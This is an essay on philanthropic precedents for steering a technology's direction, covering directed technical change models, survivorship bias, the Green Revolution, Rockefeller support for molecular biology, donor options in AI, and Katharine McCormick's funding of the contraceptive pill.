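# Philanthropic precedents for steering the direction of a technology

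## What it means for a donor to steer a technology

Donors, meaning foundations and private individuals who give money without expecting a financial return, have paid for scientific and technical work for more than a century. Historians and economists credit some of this money with changing which technologies came into use. The usual examples are the high-yield crops of the Green Revolution, the oral contraceptive and molecular biology. Several current donors who hope to influence how artificial intelligence develops treat these cases as precedents. Whether the cases support that hope depends on what the earlier donors changed.

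### Steering and hastening

The direction of a technology is which of its possible designs and uses people develop, as distinct from how fast they develop them. In *Distorted Innovation*, the MIT economist Acemoglu (2023) gives the example of the chemists Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch, whose advances early in the twentieth century led both to synthetic fertiliser and to the large-scale production of more powerful explosives. Total research spending would be the same whichever of these uses the research served.

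A push in one direction might also last in Acemoglu's model, because scientists working on the same design make one another more productive. The number of new machines N that they invent for a design depends on the number of scientists S working on it: N = η·S^(1/(1−δ)). Here η is their basic productivity, and δ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much they gain from one another. Doubling the number of scientists doubles the number of new machines when δ is zero and quadruples it when δ is one half. Over time this leads to path dependence, meaning that past advances in a design make the next ones easier. Each scientist takes the behaviour of the others as given, so a lone scientist may have no reason to move to a design that few others work on, even if a large group would do well there. A donor who pays for the whole group to move could in principle change the technology's direction, though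 Acemoglu writes about markets and public policy, and applying the model to donors is an inference.

A donor steers a technology by changing its direction, so that a different design or use prevails than would have otherwise. A donor who only brings forward a result that would have come anyway has hastened it. Suppose engineers know how to build two kinds of hearing aid, one that wearers can adjust at home and one that only a clinic can adjust. Manufacturers prefer the clinic model and will have it on sale by 1970. A donor then funds a laboratory. If the laboratory finishes the clinic model in 1965, the donor has hastened it, because people hear better five years sooner but nothing is different from 1970 on. If the laboratory finishes the home model instead, and manufacturers drop the clinic model for good, the donor appears to have steered. But perhaps a student would have built the home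 model in 1980, and it would have replaced the clinic model then. The donor's actions and the hearing aids on sale would be the same in that case, but the donor would have changed the direction only until 1980.

Whether a donor steered a technology therefore depends on what would have happened without the donor's money, which nobody observes. People who tell these stories often fail to distinguish claims about when a technology arrived from claims about whether it would have arrived at all. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *The world’s most intellectual foundation is hiring*, wrote that the Green Revolution and the pill "only happened when they did" because of two donors, which is a claim about timing. Jonathan Eig, a historian of the pill, was talking about whether the pill would have existed at all when he told National Geographic (2014) that if any one of its four main figures had dropped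 out, "this thing falls apart".

How much credit a donor earns depends on whether they hastened a technology or steered it. Hastening is worth the technology's benefit over the years gained, which can be large. Steering is worth the difference in benefit between two technologies for as long as the new direction lasts. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), describes steering as "changing where we are going, rather than just how soon we get there". Ord adds that hastening all progress at once is not reliably good, because if some later invention would end civilisation, reaching every invention a year early means reaching that one a year early too.

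The closest thing to evidence on whether an idea would have appeared anyway is how often people have the same idea independently. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy reviewed studies of how often scientists are beaten to a result and estimated that this happens to about 2 to 3 percent of projects. If that is also the yearly chance that somebody else publishes a given idea, an average paper whose author gave up would have a 54 to 67 percent chance of staying unwritten for twenty years (0.97^20 to 0.98^20). But important ideas attract more people. If the yearly chance were 10 percent, which Clancy uses as an illustration, the chance of the paper staying unwritten would fall to 12 percent.

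Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) covers only famous inventions, about 190 of them from 1800 to 1970. Potter found more than one serious effort or workable description for 105 of them, and more than one success or near-success for 72. Since the technologies that donors like to cite are also famous, the sensible first guess about any of them seems to be that the donor hastened it.

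Donors still have some room to steer. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of technical knowledge is robust but the positions of its branches are not, and a technology's direction depends largely on those branches. Cold War mathematics supports this view. When the Soviet Union opened up, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had resisted him for twenty years, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. Clancy thinks the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Potter is less sure, because his list includes inventions of that sort and still shows a high rate of duplication. But he did not count them separately, and he calls the evidence weak.

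### Who the donors were

The Rockefeller and Ford foundations employed staff to choose fields, find researchers and decide whose grants to renew. The Rockefeller projects in the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Science & Innovation* include the Hale Telescope in California, which took twenty years, and a natural sciences programme that gave molecular biology its name.

Katharine McCormick paid for most of the work on the contraceptive pill. According to PBS's *Katharine Dexter McCormick (1875-1967)*, she held a biology degree from MIT and gained control of $15 million after her husband's death in 1947. On 8 June 1953 the birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger took her to meet the biologist Gregory Pincus at his laboratory in Worcester, Massachusetts, and at the end of the meeting McCormick wrote a cheque for $40,000. Sanger had earlier suggested spreading the money over several universities,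 but McCormick wanted a product within her lifetime. She moved across the country to watch over the work and press for faster trials.

Pincus's laboratory was a donor-funded institute. Though called a foundation, it did research rather than giving grants, and it was so short of money that Pincus, according to PBS, also worked as the janitor. An institute like this lets a donor put a whole team on one problem without having to persuade a university department. The Kennedy Foundation did the same in bioethics, paying in 1971 for an institute that had 20 full-time scholars within three years.

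Much giving today goes through an adviser. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has no staff of its own. It works with Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), which has published more than most on the history of philanthropy.

In an interview for Stanford PACS, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* (2026), Tuna gave the standard account of what donors can do that others cannot. Governments have to justify their decisions to voters and businesses to shareholders, while donors face fewer such constraints. Donors can therefore wait, as the Rockefeller philanthropies did for their telescope, and take political risks. When McCormick began paying Pincus, 30 American states still had laws restricting the sale or use of contraceptives, and PBS reports that the federal government, medical institutions and the drug industry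 all avoided the research. As a contrast from public funding, the political theorist Rob Reich noted in Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy* (2013) that the US Senate had just passed a bill to end nearly all National Science Foundation support for political science.

Much of this account comes from professional grantmakers, so it needs some discounting. Reich notes that an established foundation has a reputation to lose, which makes it less willing to fail. Even Planned Parenthood, the birth-control organisation Sanger had founded, hesitated to fund the pill. McCormick, while she was fighting her husband's family over his wealth, kept to causes the family approved of, such as schizophrenia research. Not having to make a profit can also let a donor persist in a mistake for a long time. A company that makes no profit eventually closes, as Coefficient Giving (2025) points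 out, but philanthropy has no comparable mechanism. Reich also calls foundations plutocratic because their influence on policy depends on the size of their endowments, not on votes.

Donors also can't outspend companies and the federal government. Reich compared the Gates Foundation's $3 billion a year in grants with the more than $350 billion a year that companies and the federal government spent on research and development in the United States. The largest foundation of its day was giving less than one percent of that amount. A donor of any size therefore has to find work that companies and the government are not doing.

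### Why lists of successes mislead

Open Philanthropy named seven rooms in its San Francisco office after philanthropic "wins": the Green Revolution, the pill, *Sesame Street*, the Nunn-Lugar programme for securing Soviet weapons, same-sex marriage in the United States, deworming, and cage-free eggs. The list is a poor sample of precedents for steering technology because its entries were chosen for their success. Only the Green Revolution and the pill are clear cases of a new technology, and Open Philanthropy was the main funder of the cage-free campaigns.

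For example, suppose 100 donors back unproven ideas against expert advice and 2 of them succeed. A list of successes would include only those 2, so its readers would conclude that daring works without seeing the 98 equally daring donors who failed.

More scholarly collections have the same defect. For its *History of Philanthropy*, Open Philanthropy commissioned studies of cases that looked "at first glance" like strong examples of impact. In *Philanthropy's Success Stories* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, objected that a casebook of 100 foundation achievements since 1900 included no failures or dissenting views. He also thought it gave foundations too much credit, for instance by implying that Rockefeller research on population had slowed population growth.

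Karnofsky picked 14 of the 100 cases as the most impressive: 9 of the 22 from before 1950 (41%) and 5 of the 78 later ones (6%). His picks were loose impressions from a single book. He suggested that government had since taken over much of the funding donors used to provide. If he is right, the best precedents come from conditions that were already disappearing when the pill went on sale.

In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky granted that survivorship bias was possible, but argued that the examples did not come from a huge pool and that a portfolio with one such success and many similar failures would still do very well per dollar. This is a reasonable argument for taking risks, but it is less useful for choosing which risks to take, since that requires knowing how the failures differed from the successes. It also depends on the donor deserving credit for the whole success. If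 the donor only brought the result forward by a few years, there is much less benefit to weigh against the failures.

Some accounts also include disappointing cases. Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), written for Open Philanthropy, covers two stunted fields, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, although he chose cases partly for their resemblance to research on AI risk. He thought bioethics, which received $10 million to $20 million from donors and other early funders, would have grown much more slowly without the donors, "but it's hard to know for sure". Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* still bases its argument on the Green Revolution, the pill and the Salk polio vaccine, but it now acknowledges some of the organization's own disappointments, including gene-drive research against malaria that has not yet saved any lives.

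### Old sums in today's money

Writers usually convert an old sum to today's dollars by multiplying it by the rise in consumer prices since. Amazing Women in History's *Katharine McCormick, biologist & millionaire philanthropist* puts her gifts for the pill at more than $2 million, or $23 million today, which implies a multiplier of about 11.5. At that rate, the first cheque of $40,000 would be about $460,000. Writers do not always say whether they have adjusted for inflation. PBS says McCormick inherited $15 million, while Eig spoke in 2014 of hundreds of millions. Inflation may explain most of that gap, since $15 million in 1947 had the buying power of roughly $160 million in 2014.

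A donor's share of a field's funding is usually a better measure of their ability to steer it than the inflation-adjusted size of their gift. Adjusting for inflation shows what the gift could buy in salaries and equipment, but it is a poor guide to how large the gift was relative to other funding. Karnofsky notes that the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, grew from $2.4 million in 1945 to $5.5 billion in 1985. Consumer prices rose roughly sixfold over the same period. A donor who matched the whole NIH budget in 1945, and whose giving then kept pace with inflation, would have given about $14 million in 1985, or a quarter of one percent of what the NIH spent that year.

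### Six candidate conditions

If donors did sometimes steer, something about those situations presumably made it possible. Six conditions are worth testing:

- *Neglect*: firms and governments able to fund the work decline to do so.
- *Readiness*: the underlying science is far enough along that focused work can finish the job.
- *Affordable decisive step*: the step that changes the path costs no more than the donor can pay.
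- *Large adopter*: a government or firm takes up the result and spreads it at its own expense.
- *Lead time*: the donor has years to work before well-funded competitors enter.
- *Self-sustaining use*: the new direction persists after the donor's money stops.

These six conditions are only candidates. Anyone could compile such a list from the successes, and a condition belongs on it only if the failures tended to lack it. Some of the six are also hard to satisfy together. The readier the science is, the more likely it is that somebody else would soon have finished the work, in which case the donor hastened the technology rather than steered it. And a neglected technology with a large adopter requires governments or firms that refuse to pay for the research but later pay to spread the result.

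Donors might want to steer AI in different directions. Acemoglu argues that many researchers prize algorithms that match people at a range of tasks, and that this tilts effort towards automation. His alternative resembles augmentation tools, AI systems built to support human judgement and work rather than act on their own. Tuna's concern is safety, which she portrays as neglected. She told Stanford PACS that commercial incentives to advance AI capabilities are extremely strong and that nothing comparable rewards deploying the systems safely. She and Moskovitz began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, which gave them some lead time. The question in late 2026 is whether AI development still meets enough of the six conditions for a donor to change what the firms build.

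## Four views of what donors can do

People draw very different conclusions about what donors can do from the same few cases. Some writers think a donor with enough nerve can create a field. Others think donors get credit for work that governments, companies and scientists did. Several people who fund or build AI outside the big companies think donors matter only where those companies see no profit. Some critics focus more on who gave donors the right to influence a technology than on how much influence they can have.

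### Concentrated early money can create a direction

Eric Gilliam, who writes about the history of research and development, argued on the blog FreakTakes in May 2026 that donors should copy Warren Weaver. Weaver was a Rockefeller Foundation officer who put most of his division's money into molecular biology for about two decades and then moved on to crop research. Gilliam's post began as an entry for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's prize for ideas on how to spend what might be hundreds of billions of dollars on making AI go well.

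Gilliam describes the method as "true specialization in an extremely young field". A young field needs a donor because hardly anyone else will pay for it. Review panels at the NIH can lean towards consensus work in existing fields, and venture capitalists want a profit within about ten years. Specialising matters, in Weaver's view, because grants in a single field reinforce one another and lose their effect when scattered. The method produces little for years. Gilliam thinks donors lack the courage and trust it requires, because at most foundations an officer who tried it would get impatient, scared or fired before it produced results.

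Open Philanthropy also favours risky grants, but it spreads its money across many of them. It judges a grant by expected value, the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability, so a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths is as good as one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Gilliam thinks AI's new donors have enough money to back several people like Weaver at once, but not enough to find one by backing everybody. He allows in a footnote that $1 billion a year might be enough to diversify in cheap subjects such as the social sciences.

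Weaver may just have been lucky. Gilliam replies that Weaver also saw the promise of computing early. He co-authored the book edition of Claude Shannon's theory of communication, and Gilliam connects him with the grant for the 1956 Dartmouth summer conference on AI. This is some evidence of skill, but Gilliam chose Weaver from a century of foundation officers because of his record, and Rockefeller money gave him more chances than most officers had to fund something that succeeded.

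### Why a temporary push might last

Economists have a more general reason to think that early money could have permanent effects. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, model an economy that can produce its goods with clean machines or dirty ones. In each period every scientist chooses which kind to improve, and goes where the expected profit is higher. If research on both kinds is equally likely to succeed, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is

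Π_c/Π_d = (p_c/p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c/L_d) × (A_c/A_d)

Here p is the price of what each kind of machine produces, L is the number of workers using it, A is the quality it has already reached, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how heavily production relies on machines. The quality ratio attracts scientists to the more advanced kind, because each improvement builds on the last. The worker ratio attracts them to the kind with the larger market. The price ratio attracts them to the less advanced kind, because it produces less and its output is more expensive.

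Which pull is stronger depends on how easily buyers can replace one kind of output with the other. The elasticity of substitution, ε, is the percentage by which relative use rises when the relative price falls by 1 percent. If ε is above 1, scientists work on the more advanced kind and its lead grows. A temporary subsidy can reverse this by getting scientists to improve the less advanced kind. Once that kind is far enough ahead, they keep working on it without the subsidy.

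The two hearing aids from the earlier example show the size of the push. Suppose the home model has a quality of 50 and the clinic model 100, and that a year's work by the whole field improves either one by 10 percent. With α at one third and ε at 2.5, the profit ratio equals the quality ratio, so a researcher who could earn $100,000 from improving the clinic model would earn $50,000 from improving the home model. Without a donor, everybody works on the clinic model, and after eight years it leads by 214 to 50.

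Now a donor tops up what researchers earn from the home model, by just enough to make them switch:

| Start of year | Quality of home model | Quality of clinic model | Top-up needed (just over) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 100% |
| 3 | 61 | 100 | 65% |
| 5 | 73 | 100 | 37% |
| 8 | 97 | 100 | 3% |
| 9 | 107 | 100 | none |

The donor can stop after eight years and the researchers will stay. If the donor stops after seven, they all return to the clinic model and the gap opens again. Waiting is expensive because a donor who starts eight years late has to begin with a top-up of about 330 percent and keep paying for sixteen years.

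The example needs several assumptions, and some of them are demanding:

- The two designs have to be close substitutes. If they are complements (ε below 1), like a hearing aid and its battery, research drifts towards whichever lags behind and a temporary subsidy changes nothing in the long run. If ε is only slightly above 1 (below 1.5 in this example), the research moves for good but production with the old design keeps growing.
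- Progress on one design must not help the other very much. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for some carry-over.
- The backward design has to be about as easy to improve. If research on the home model succeeded half as often, it would have to become twice as good as the clinic model before researchers stayed with it unpaid, and the donor would have to pay for 29 years instead of 8.
- Researchers have to be able to switch designs at once and at no cost.
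- Nobody can bid against the donor. A clinic manufacturer that raised its own pay would raise the donor's bill too.

The donor also has to be able to afford the top-up for everybody, whereas in the original model the government pays for it with a tax on households. In the first year the top-up is a little over $50,000 per researcher, which comes to $2 million in a field of 40 people and $2 billion in a field of 40,000. This is probably the best economic argument for Gilliam's insistence on very young fields, because only they are small enough for a donor to redirect as a whole.

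There is evidence that research responds to incentives and then continues in the same direction. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion et al.) uses several decades of car-industry patents from 80 countries and finds that firms patented more clean technology when fuel cost more. Their choice between clean and dirty technology also depended on what they and others had patented before. But fuel prices affect every firm at once and for years at a time, and few donors can influence an industry that widely or for that long.

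### Donors take credit for what others did

In *The Green Revolution is a Warning, not a Blueprint* (The India Forum, 2023), Glenn Davis Stone of Sweet Briar College disputes the donors' most famous success. In the usual story, India could not feed its growing population until 1967, when it began distributing wheat developed by the Rockefeller plant breeder Norman Borlaug. Stone argues that India imported wheat because of its own policies. Nehru's government put heavy industry first, accepted surplus American grain as cheap food for city workers, and urged farmers to grow export crops such as jute.

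Stone attributes most of the wheat boom after 1967 to the end of a drought and a government decision to pay farmers more for wheat. Farmers planted more wheat and less of other crops, so total food grain production grew no faster than before. In Stone's account, the new seeds responded better than many Indian varieties to heavy doses of fertiliser but were not inherently more productive.

Stone denies that the change in Indian farming produced more food. Even if he is right, Indian farming may still have shifted towards agriculture that depends on imported fertiliser, and the donors may have helped to cause that shift. His argument therefore weakens the claim that the foundations did good more than the claim that they steered Indian farming.

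The historian Pnina Abir-Am raised a similar doubt about molecular biology in 1982, as García Deister (2011) recounts in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller*. The Rockefeller Foundation was one of the steadiest sources of money while biology was turning molecular, between 1930 and 1960, but Abir-Am argued that this doesn't show it mattered to the rise of the new discipline in the 1960s. The foundation paid well-chosen scientists to bring the tools of physics into biology. Abir-Am accepts that this sped up the study of life at the level of molecules, but considers the foundation's contribution to the discipline itself more apparent than real.

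Four historians published replies. One, Edward Yoxen, argued that the foundation had selected problems, methods and experimental systems and had tried to change what counted as an explanation in biology. That would be a fairly strong form of steering, because it would have changed the questions biologists asked.

García Deister warns that a plan can look more far-sighted in hindsight than it was, because scientists keep reformulating open problems as they work on them. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod published the operon model, which describes how bacteria switch groups of genes on and off. Historians often present it as the solution to a fundamental problem that the foundation had identified decades earlier, which makes the foundation's plan seem to have worked. The same caution applies to Gilliam's count of the Nobel Prizes that Rockefeller grantees went on to win.

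People also had reasons to claim credit at the time. According to History News Network, the governments of India and Pakistan and the Rockefeller Foundation all attributed the big harvest to their own programmes, while CIA analysts were deeply sceptical. None of this establishes what would have happened without the foundations. Even if a government did a great deal, it might have done less with the seeds it already had.

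### Donors can steer only where industry is absent

A more practical view comes from people who have watched companies take over a field that donors used to help support. Several of them spoke to The Chronicle of Philanthropy for *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). One was Mark Greaves, who runs the AI institute at Schmidt Sciences, part of the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. Greaves said AI had been "kind of sleepy" ten years earlier, and philanthropy had room to move it forward.

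Donors had less room to act as costs rose. OpenAI spent $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and more than $100 million on its latest model by early 2025. Companies also outbid nonprofits for staff. EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, has a budget of under $3 million a year. Its leader, Stella Biderman, has seen employees triple or quadruple their pay by leaving for companies such as Google and Anthropic. EleutherAI no longer focuses on building the largest open models, because others with far bigger budgets are doing it.

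Ted Schmitt of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit set up by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, concludes that donors and nonprofits should leave to companies whatever companies will pay for. The remaining gaps tend to be in policy, in ethics and safety, and in making the technology available to poor countries. His institute now builds tools such as Skylight, which detects illegal fishing. Mike Kubzansky, who heads the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder, agrees that donors can't compete on capital spending. He wants them to fund AI's "seat belts and catalytic converters", such as tools for detecting deepfakes and systems for auditing models.

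This view's strength is that it doesn't require a donor to outspend anybody. But a program that finds illegal fishing boats doesn't change the companies' main products, so this is steering on a small scale. Kubzansky's own comparison to seat belts and catalytic converters suggests that larger changes would take regulation, since both became standard largely because governments required them.

The Omidyar Network also tries to influence companies' core business, rather than only filling gaps. It has bought a stake in Anthropic with the stated aim of maintaining the company's ethical commitments, supported antitrust lawsuits against Google, and helped petition California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit.

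The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) reports that ten foundations formed a coalition, Humanity AI, in October 2025 to loosen AI developers' hold on the technology. The commitment is spread over five years, and the resulting $100 million a year is about what OpenAI had been spending to train a single model. The coalition can hardly outspend the developers, so it would have to work through other means, such as law or public opinion.

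### Who authorised the donor?

The judge Richard Posner described the perpetual charitable foundation as "answerable to nobody" and wondered why people didn't regard it as a scandal. Rob Reich starts from this remark in Boston Review. Voters can remove a politician and customers can leave a company, but people who dislike what a foundation does have no way to stop it.

The money is also not entirely the donor's. In the United States, gifts to a foundation and most of its endowment's earnings are untaxed, and tax relief for all charitable giving cost the Treasury an estimated $53.7 billion in 2011. According to a story Reich retells, the financier George Soros settled an argument at his foundation by saying that it was his money, and a junior employee replied that about half of it would otherwise have been in the Treasury.

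Reich still thinks foundations can be good for a democracy. One of his arguments is that politicians tend to fund what the median voter wants, whereas donors can pay for things that only a minority values. He admits that this mostly means a wealthy minority. He prefers an argument from discovery, in which foundations serve as society's risk capital. Donors can wait longer than companies and politicians, so a foundation can run a risky experiment for twenty years, and everyone else can copy it if it works.

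This defence covers only foundations that take risks companies and officials avoid, in pursuit of aims the public shares, such as better schools, when nobody knows the best way to achieve them. They should let governments or firms take over what works instead of running it forever. They also need to be large enough to employ people who can learn from the results, and Reich tentatively suggests a minimum of $10 million or $50 million in assets. In his reply to critics in Boston Review, he also favours foundations that commit to spending all their money and closing. He does not say that existing foundations meet this standard, and quotes one observer who says they lag behind change.

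This argument relies heavily on the handover. When a foundation has tested a new kind of school, elected officials can look at the results and decline to pay for more. But if companies adopt a technology and it keeps improving, as in the model with clean and dirty machines, the public may not get to decide until reversing it has become expensive. Reich writes mainly about social policy, and his defence seems weaker for a donor who succeeds in permanently changing a technology.

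*The Power and Influence of Grantors*, a response to Reich in Boston Review, argues that independent foundations can check one another as well as the government, but warns of the danger when universities rely on foundation money. If a donor follows Gilliam's advice and becomes the main supporter of a young field, there is no other foundation to check that donor, and the people best able to criticise the programme depend on its grants.

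Critics of the Green Revolution think that donors' power is hard to see because it looks like expertise. The Cambridge geographer David Nally makes this argument in *The Green Revolution as Philanthropy*, published on HistPhil, a blog on the history of philanthropy that Open Philanthropy has supported. Nally writes that the Rockefeller philanthropies treated rural poverty as a problem of backward farming. They tried to reform farmers in the American South with demonstration farms and growing competitions, and later took the approach to Mexico and South Asia. In his account, putting scientists in charge narrowed the problem to seeds, fertiliser and irrigation, and made the programme look disinterested. People might have questioned the motives of an oil or steel magnate, but they found it much harder to argue with experts, so governing through philanthropy was "an insurance against the charge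 of political machinations".

Kumar and Brooks (2021) make a related point in *Bridges, platforms, and satellites* about the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, to which the Ford and Rockefeller foundations pledged $7 million in 1959. They argue that by creating a new institute, the foundations deliberately bypassed the region's new governments, trade unions and peasants. All of these objections assume that donors have real influence. If Stone were right that the harvests would have come anyway, the donors would have had less influence for anyone to authorise.

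### Where the views part

The disagreement about the counterfactual is partly about timing. Abir-Am can accept that Rockefeller money sped biology up, and Gilliam can accept that somebody would eventually have studied molecules, while they still disagree about whether the field would have taken a different form without the money. Places the donors did not reach offer a useful comparison. *Roundtable* (2017) discusses the work of the historian Sigrid Schmalzer, who describes a Green Revolution that was also "Red", with Chinese proponents of its own. If China arrived at similar crops without the foundations, the case that donors steered the technology is weaker.

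Reich and Stone see the role of the state differently. Reich considers a foundation's invention successful when a government spreads it, and he lists the Green Revolution among the foundations' greatest accomplishments. Stone thinks government policy explains the Green Revolution's results without the invention. A review in The Wire of a history of the Indian case calls the central government's role "decisive" while crediting Rockefeller with the seeds. The policy and the seeds may both have been necessary, in which case it makes little sense to divide the credit between them.

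It is harder to tell whether money draws talent into a field or follows it there. In the model with clean and dirty machines, scientists go wherever the pay is better. Rheinberger (2012), in *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology*, says the Rockefeller Foundation played a vital early role in the field, but adds that many of the field's founders were émigrés and that fascism had driven a large number of them out of Europe. The foundation helped many of these refugees settle, but it did not cause them to leave. It would help to know how many grantees took up molecular biology after the money arrived and how many were already working on it.

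Gilliam's optimism and Greaves's experience both bear on what happens when companies enter a field. A donor's chosen direction can last if it has become the profitable one by then, as the home hearing aid had in year nine. A direction that requires people to give up profit is much less likely to last. OpenAI, for example, began as a nonprofit funded by donations and took on a profit-making form within four years.

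The last dispute is over the donor's independence. Gilliam and Reich think it allows a donor to wait, while Posner and Nally think it leaves the donor unrestrained. Kumar and Brooks doubt that the big American foundations were so independent, because their programmes abroad fitted closely with American foreign policy during the Cold War. Donors don't answer to voters or shareholders, but those who share the government's aims or own part of a company in the field may still be less free to choose a different direction.

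## The contraceptive pill: would it have come without Katharine McCormick?

Katharine McCormick's support for the contraceptive pill is the simplest of the donors' success stories, since she backed one laboratory and one product, which was on sale seven years later. Her effect is also easier to check than most donors', because drug companies, other donors and other scientists were working on closely related problems, and what they did gives some idea of what would have happened without her.

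### What scientists knew by 1951

A woman's ovary normally releases an egg about every twenty-eight days, after the pituitary gland sends out a burst of luteinising hormone (LH). The spot the egg came from then makes another hormone, progesterone, which prepares the lining of the womb for a fertilised egg and keeps the pituitary from releasing more LH. *The Hormonal Control of Ovulation and Early Development*, a paper in Postgraduate Medicine, gives this as the reason women don't ovulate during pregnancy. Taking enough progesterone also stops ovulation in a woman who isn't pregnant, so there is no egg to fertilise.

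In 1921 the Austrian physiologist Ludwig Haberlandt suggested that an ovarian extract might work as a contraceptive for women. He had transplanted ovaries from pregnant rabbits and guinea pigs into animals that weren't pregnant, and the recipients became temporarily sterile. In 1937 A. W. Makepeace and two colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania gave progesterone to rabbits, which ovulate only after mating. The rabbits mated but did not ovulate.

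Hardly anybody followed this up. In *The Birth of the Pill*, Eig (2014) blames the lack of money and prestige in contraceptive research, and the cost of progesterone. The cost soon fell. In the early 1940s the chemist Russell Marker learned to make progesterone from Mexican yams, and he helped found Syntex in Mexico City to produce it. According to American Heritage's *The Story Of The Pill*, a gram cost $18 in 1945, and by 1952 Syntex was selling it in bulk for 48 cents. A woman needed at least 300 milligrams a day by mouth, so a twenty-day course would have cost at least $108 at the 1945 price and about $3 at the 1952 bulk price.

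Natural progesterone still made a poor pill, because the body breaks it down quickly. Even at high doses, between 6 and 27 percent of women's test results indicated ovulation, depending on the test. But in October 1951 Carl Djerassi, a chemist at Syntex, made norethindrone, a synthetic version that worked by mouth and was at least ten times as strong. Frank Colton at G. D. Searle, a Chicago drug company, made a closely related compound, norethynodrel, in 1952 or 1953. Both companies paid for the chemistry themselves, and they were looking for drugs to treat menstrual and other gynaecological disorders, not for a contraceptive.

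### Who paid, and how much

Accounts disagree about when McCormick first met Pincus. American Heritage and the Margaret Sanger Papers Project's *Sanger's Role in the Development of Contraceptive Technologies* (1993) both say 1951, although American Heritage says that nobody wrote it down. PBS's *A Timeline of Contraception* says that only Sanger met him in 1951, at a dinner, and that McCormick first met him at the laboratory visit of June 1953.

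The PBS version fits the funding history much better. In 1951 Pincus asked Planned Parenthood for $3,100, including $1,200 for rabbits, and Eig reports that he accepted Sanger's offer of about $2,000. In October he asked Searle, whose research director called his previous work for the company "a lamentable failure" and refused. Planned Parenthood stopped paying in January 1952, and the project stalled. It's hard to see why Pincus would have struggled for funding if McCormick, one of the richest women in America, had already promised him all the money he needed.

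When McCormick asked how much he needed, Pincus dodged the question several times and then said $125,000. He later told his wife that the figure had come off the top of his head. McCormick wrote a first cheque for $40,000 and promised the rest as soon as she could arrange it. A lawyer at her Chicago bank recalled in a letter to American Heritage (1993) that his job was to make sure her money reached Worcester every month.

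Philanthropy Roundtable's *Spawning Birth Control* puts McCormick's later payments at $150,000 to $180,000 a year and the total at more than $2 million. American Heritage gives a total of nearly $2 million, and the Margaret Sanger Papers Project gives about $3 million. At that yearly rate, she would have paid $1.05 million to $1.26 million in the seven years before the pill's approval in June 1960. If the total was about $2 million, she probably paid much of it after the pill was on sale.

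Philanthropy Roundtable also calls McCormick the sole funder, which is slightly wrong. Planned Parenthood's grant came first, though it was a fraction of one percent of what she gave. Searle employed Pincus as a consultant for years and supplied the pills for the trials for free. Clarence Gamble, a doctor, paid for a second trial in Puerto Rico. Local donors, companies and government grants had also helped pay for the building Pincus worked in and for his colleagues. PBS's claim that McCormick provided "almost every single dollar" is fair for the work of turning a known hormone into a contraceptive, but it leaves out the cost of inventing the hormone.

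### Why nobody else would pay

Searle had several reasons to refuse. There were state laws against contraceptives, and its executives worried about a Catholic boycott. Catholics made up a quarter of the population, and PBS's *G.D. Searle Develops the Pill* says the company feared losing a quarter of its staff and much of its hospital business. The executives also didn't believe there was a market, because they could not imagine a healthy woman taking a drug every day that neither treated nor prevented a disease. By giving Pincus samples, Searle kept a stake in the project at very little cost, and it kept quiet about its part in the trials.

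Governments avoided the field for longer. In Britain, the Medical Research Council refused in 1956 even to monitor the new drug because it thought the subject too sensitive. President Eisenhower said in 1959 that birth control was "not our business". The medical philanthropist Mary Lasker said in an oral history (*Mary Lasker*, Columbia University Libraries) that even after the pill's success, the National Institutes of Health was spending only about $6 million of its $880 million budget on fertility control. She put this down to fear of Catholic congressmen.

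Yet many people had noticed the opportunity. In 1952 the Conservation Foundation, a New York organisation worried about population growth, set up a working group that included the physicist Leo Szilard and Planned Parenthood's director of research. The foundation published *The Physiological Approach to Fertility Control* on 1 April 1953, ten weeks before McCormick's first cheque. The group concluded that the science was ready for a programme of applied research, which it would not have been twenty-five years earlier, but that social barriers were keeping reputable scientists away.

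It listed twenty-five leads, including progesterone. The group thought that chemical relatives of progesterone might stop ovulation with less bleeding. It recommended finding the right dose in rats and other animals before running small trials on women, which was much the same as what Pincus was about to do.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

McCormick's money restarted the work. Pincus asked drug companies for samples, and Min-Chueh Chang, who ran most of the animal experiments, screened them. American Heritage gives the number of compounds as fifteen and O&G Magazine's *Making headlines* gives it as nearly 200, but both report that Syntex's and Searle's were among the most promising.

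Pincus was not a physician, so he needed one to test the hormones on women. He found John Rock, a Harvard gynaecologist and devout Catholic who had openly supported birth control for twenty years. Rock was already giving estrogen and progesterone to infertile patients in the hope that they would conceive after stopping, and 13 of his first 80 patients became pregnant soon afterwards. He was therefore suppressing ovulation in women before McCormick paid for anything.

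In 1954 Pincus and Rock gave the new pills to 50 women in Massachusetts. They presented this as a fertility study because helping people use contraception was a crime in the state. None of the women ovulated. Pincus announced the results at a conference in Tokyo in October 1955. McCormick paid for the trip, but Rock refused to go because he thought it was too early to announce the results.

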